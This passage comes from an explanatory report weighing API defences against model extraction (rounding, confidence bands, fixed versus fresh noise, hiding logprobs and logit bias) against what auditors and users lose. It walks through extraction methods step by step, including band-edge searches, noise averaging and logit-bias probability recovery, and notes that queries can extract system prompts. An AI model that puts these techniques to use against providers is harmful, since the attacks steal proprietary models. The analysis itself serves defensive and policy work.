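Each exact confidence score gives the attacker one equation in the model's unknown weights and constant. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough. The researchers trained a model to recognise digits on Amazon's prediction service and then attacked it as an outsider would. The attack took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost 7 cents. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

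They then repeated the attack on models with several classes, rounding the scores first. They measured only how much rounding hindered the attacker, so the last column below is a calculation of how much it might hinder an honest user. It assumes that the user accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.7, that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the provider rounds to the nearest value.

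| Score reported | Effect on the attack | Answers wrongly accepted because of rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 5 decimal places | None | 0.0005% |
| 4 decimal places | None | 0.005% |
| 3 decimal places | Weaker, but far better than using labels alone | 0.05% |
| 2 decimal places | Weaker, but far better than using labels alone | 0.5% |
| Label only | About 100 times as many queries | The user has no score to check |

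Rounding the scores to two decimal places therefore removes little information that this user needs, but it doesn't protect the model much. Removing the scores hinders the attacker more and leaves the user with no measure of uncertainty. Without scores, an attacker could still build a copy that agreed with the original more than 99.9% of the time, using about 26,000 queries on average.

Rounding worked better against a different attack, in which Tramèr and colleagues copied decision trees by using each confidence score to identify the branch that produced it. If two branches have scores of 0.91304 and 0.91327, rounding to three places makes the scores identical, and the attacker can miss the split between the branches. Rounding to three or four places severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees, but on two of them the attack weakened only when the researchers rounded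 to two places.

Rounding a language model's probabilities to two decimal places loses more information about rare outputs than rounding their logarithms (logprobs) to two places. If the provider rounds probabilities, a token with a probability of 0.003 becomes 0, and so does the probability of any sentence that contains it, so an auditor can't tell how rare that sentence is. If the provider rounds logprobs, each token's probability changes by at most about 0.5% of its own value. The probability of a ten-token sentence would then be off by at most about 5%, so an auditor could still tell a failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 from a common one.

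Storing a model's weights at lower precision doesn't have the same effect. When Carlini and colleagues stored the weights of LLaMA 7B in 8 bits and then in 4 bits, they recovered the same model width with the same number of queries each time.

### Bands of 0.1

Much coarser rounding can remove the fine differences that extraction needs without changing the overseer's decisions. Suppose a company sends an answer to a human reviewer when the model's confidence is below 0.7, and the provider reports only a band, such as "0.6 to 0.7" or "0.7 to 0.8". Because 0.7 is the edge of a band, the company makes the same decisions as before. A company with a threshold of 0.75 would lose information it needs, because it couldn't tell 0.71 from 0.79.

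Suppose an attacker wants to copy a logistic model with one input, where w is 0.4 and b is 0.9. If the model reports exact scores, the attacker can query x = 0 and x = 1 and get 0.711 and 0.786. The log-odds of these scores are 0.9 and 1.3. The first is b, and the difference between them is w, so two queries are enough to copy the model.

With bands, both queries return "0.7 to 0.8". The attacker learns only that each log-odds value lies between 0.847 and 1.386. So w could be anything from -0.539 to 0.539, and the attacker can't tell whether raising x makes the model more or less confident.

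But the attacker can look for the edges of a band. The report changes from "0.7 to 0.8" to "0.8 to 0.9" at x = 1.216, where the confidence is exactly 0.8. At the band's lower edge, x = -0.132, the confidence is exactly 0.7. The attacker can again calculate w and b from these two values. Finding each edge to an accuracy of 0.001 by repeatedly halving a range of 10 takes about 14 queries, so the attacker needs about 28 queries instead of two.

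This halving search works because the attacker can change x by as little as a thousandth. An attacker can't adjust words that finely, so coarse bands should protect a language model better than they protect a loan model. Logit bias is the exception, because users can adjust it as finely as they like. The simplest attack by Carlini and colleagues on an API without logprobs runs the same search on the logit bias instead of x, and it took ten queries per logit.

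Bands of this width would also hide changes to a model. In the earlier logprob-tracking example, "The" fell from 0.37 to 0.33 and "A" rose from 0.14 to 0.17. Neither token would have changed band, so an auditor who read only the bands would have missed the update.

### Why averaging defeats fresh noise

A provider could instead add random noise to each score. If the noise is new each time and has a standard deviation of σ, the average of N replies to the same query has a standard deviation of

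σ / √N

because positive and negative errors tend to cancel. Suppose the true confidence is 0.74 and σ is 0.05. A user who asks once and applies a threshold of 0.7 will make the wrong decision 21% of the time. An attacker who asks 100 times gets an average that is typically within 0.005 of the truth, about as good as a score rounded to two places. Fresh noise therefore does most harm to people who ask once, and most of them are honest.

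Adding fresh noise to each reply can undo the protection of bands. Without noise, a score of 0.74 always falls in the band from 0.7 to 0.8. With noise, about 21% of replies fall below the band and 12% above it, and an attacker who counts them can estimate where in the band the true score lies.

The remedy is to add the same noise whenever a prompt is repeated, for example by generating the noise from the prompt and a secret key. Each repetition then returns the same error, so averaging doesn't help. Carlini and colleagues used this kind of noise when they measured how the error in an attacker's copy of the output layer depends on the amount of noise added to the logits. They didn't measure how much less useful the noisy logits would be to honest users.

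Fixed noise has an advantage for auditors who track logprobs, because an error that is the same before and after a possible model change cancels out. The provider would have to keep the same key when it updates the model, or every new key would look like a new model. Fixed noise is less reliable against attacks on ordinary classifiers, because a tiny change to the input gives a new error but almost the same true score. It also gives honest users a wrong number that they can't correct by repeating the query.

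### Closing a leak or raising its price

Some restrictions close a leak, while others only increase the number of queries an attacker needs to exploit it. If replies still depend on the hidden value, an attacker with unlimited queries will eventually find it. For example, when a provider hides logprobs but samples answers from the same probabilities, an attacker can still estimate those probabilities by sending the same query many times.

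Carlini and colleagues give a striking example of a restriction that looks as if it closes a leak. They imagine an API that reports the logprob of the top token only, and that lets users lower a token's logit by exactly 1 but never raise it. A user of this API can never bring an unlikely token into view. But lowering a token frees some probability for the others, so the top token's own probability rises. In the A, B, C example from the first section, lowering C by 1 raises A from 0.665 to 0.705. If p is A's probability before the change and p′ is its probability after, then

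probability of C = (1 - p/p′) / (1 - 1/e)

which gives 0.09, the right answer. This method needs one query per logit, although it is much less precise than the team's best attack.

Rounding would help here. If C had a probability of 0.001, lowering it would raise A's probability by only 0.0004, which would not show if the API reported two decimal places. So two weak restrictions can protect more together than either does alone, until the attacker finds another setting to exploit.

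Hiding logprobs while keeping logit bias also only increases the number of queries an attack needs. Each reply names one token, which limits the information it can carry. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, under simplified assumptions, an attacker therefore needs at least 1.5 to 3.6 queries per logit, depending on the precision. Their own attack uses 3.7, so it is already close to the limit. By contrast, removing logit bias stopped all their attacks.

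Kaneko and Baldwin, in *Bits Leaked per Query*, estimated how many bits of information each API reply gives an attacker about the target, and compared this with the number of queries that attacks needed. They tested seven models and three kinds of attack: extracting system prompts, getting a model to produce harmful output, and recovering text that a model had been trained to forget. Attacks that adapted to each reply needed about a thousand queries with the answer text alone, about a hundred with logits as well, and a few dozen with the full reasoning. Doubling the number of bits per reply roughly halved the number of queries needed. Attacks that only paraphrased a set of prepared prompts gained nothing from the logits, because they did not use them.

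The paper also claims that no attacker can succeed with fewer than log₂(1/ε)/I queries, where ε is the accepted chance of failure and I is the number of bits leaked per query. This bound can't hold in general. If a single reply reveals a yes-or-no fact outright, I is 1 and one query is enough, but the formula requires 6.6 queries for a failure rate of 1%. The measured query counts, which don't depend on this proof, are more useful.

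A tenfold increase in price deters an attacker only if the starting price was substantial. At the GPT-6.1 Sol price used earlier, with 300 reasoning tokens per reply, 100 queries cost about 30 cents and 1,000 cost about $3, and anyone who wants a company's system prompt can afford either. But a high enough price works as well as closing the leak. Estimating a one-in-a-billion token probability to within a tenth of its value takes about 100 billion samples, so hiding logprobs and removing logit bias protect the output layer from anyone who has to rely on sampling.

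### Security guidance and transparency guidance

Published security advice mostly favours showing less. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a widely used list of risks from the software security nonprofit OWASP, tells developers to "restrict or obfuscate the exposure of logit_bias and logprobs in API responses" and to provide only necessary information. (Logit bias is a request setting, so responses don't expose it.) The entry cites the 2024 attack on OpenAI's output layers but doesn't discuss what auditors would lose.

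OWASP's guide *Input threats* lists "obscure confidence" among its general controls because many attacks rely on detailed output. It adds that hiding output does little if the attacker can practise on the same model or a similar one, which anyone can do with an open-weight model.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to a copy of its output obfuscation entry kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, less faithful outputs can make it harder to extract information about a model and to optimise attacks against it. MITRE's *Discover AI Model Outputs* gives class scores as an example of outputs that a system doesn't need in order to function and that end users aren't meant to see.

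Real cases support part of this advice. MITRE describes how researchers at Silent Break Security built a copy of Proofpoint's email filter in 2019 and used it to write malicious emails that scored well enough to pass. But MITRE also describes a Berkeley group that copied commercial translation services through their public interfaces and came close to the quality of the originals. The valuable output in that case was the translation itself, which a translation service has to return.

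Guidance on transparency assumes that people need to know how far to trust a model's output. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt et al., 2021) argues that developers should measure uncertainty and communicate it to the people who use or are affected by a model. In 2024, American, Canadian and British regulators published principles asking makers of medical devices that use machine learning to tell users about a device's performance and limitations. A confidence score or prediction set can also show a doctor whether a particular scan is difficult, which overall performance figures can't. Cresswell also argues for reporting uncertainty so that users can judge when to ignore the model, but accepts that every extra output gives attackers more information to exploit.

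The new edition of OWASP's list, published in August (OWASP, 2026), gives more weight to the problem that uncertainty reports address. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the edition draws on 7,714 recorded incidents as well as a vote among practitioners. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, the largest gap on the list, and it rose from ninth place to seventh. OWASP is concerned that a confident wrong answer can now trigger an action by another system. A confidence score that stopped the action would therefore also be a security measure.

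The two kinds of guidance are fairly easy to reconcile for most end users. A doctor deciding whether to order a second test, or a program deciding whether to call a person, can work with three or four bands and does not need the probabilities of 20 tokens. The guidance does conflict for auditors, because tracking changes and detecting lies depend on small differences that coarse reports remove. A provider could follow both sets of advice by showing everyone bands and giving finer numbers to those who can explain why they need them. Cresswell recommends that developers rank such aims for each application before building it, then measure how each fix affects the others. This takes more work than switching off logprobs, which may be one reason switching them off is popular.

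### Who pays when access is cut

Restricted access most hinders people who need many precise answers but have one account and a small budget. Distillers can buy thousands of accounts, and they mostly want text anyway. The large evaluators have agreements with the companies, but a two-person audit group or a doctoral student usually has neither an agreement nor many accounts.

How much the loss of logprobs matters depends on the test. At GPT-4.1 prices, tracking all 189 endpoints in the study by Chauvin and colleagues every hour for a year would cost about $26 with logprobs, about $420 with the text-only method that uses nearly tied prompts, and about $63,000 with repeated algebra questions. Most university groups could afford $420, so losing logprobs is tolerable for this purpose as long as the provider doesn't also disable the cheaper text-only method.

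Other tests have no such substitute. Without logprobs, the 48-question lie detector needs about 1,400 replies per suspected lie. On GPT-6.1 Sol, these would cost roughly $4 if the model reasons briefly and $280 if it reasons at length. Checking 1,000 statements would therefore cost between $4,000 and $280,000, which a company or government institute could afford but a student could not.

Limits on the number of requests have a similar effect. OWASP gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 queries. At one query a minute, the attack takes about a week, which gives the provider time to notice. At the same rate, an auditor would need about 208 days to collect the 300,000 samples needed to look for a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 answers. An attacker with 100 accounts could send all 10,000 queries in under two hours, unless the provider also limits total use. The auditor could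 also open more accounts, but would then look even more like a distiller.

The 2026 edition of OWASP's list may add to this pressure. Invicti reports that the list's entry on unbounded consumption now focuses on attackers who trigger expensive computation at little cost to themselves, and that it recommends spending caps and token-based limits. These are sensible protections against runaway bills, but they would also stop an auditor who is willing to pay for 300,000 long answers, unless the provider makes an exception.

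Privacy noise can make a model less helpful to its users without their knowing it. Cresswell cites studies in which people made more accurate decisions when a model gave them shorter prediction sets. Sets tend to be longer for groups on which the model is less accurate, so those groups get less help. Adding privacy noise lengthens the sets further. A hospital that adds noise to protect patient records may therefore give its doctors the least useful advice about the patients for whom its model is already least accurate.

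Academic researchers can partly avoid the restrictions by studying open-weight models, and many of the experiments on hallucination, honesty and rare behaviour have used them. But the findings may not apply to the closed models that most people use. For example, the probes that detect invented facts did worse on text from larger models. If a closed model's developer disputes such a finding, a researcher can't repeat the experiment on that model without access to its logprobs or activations.
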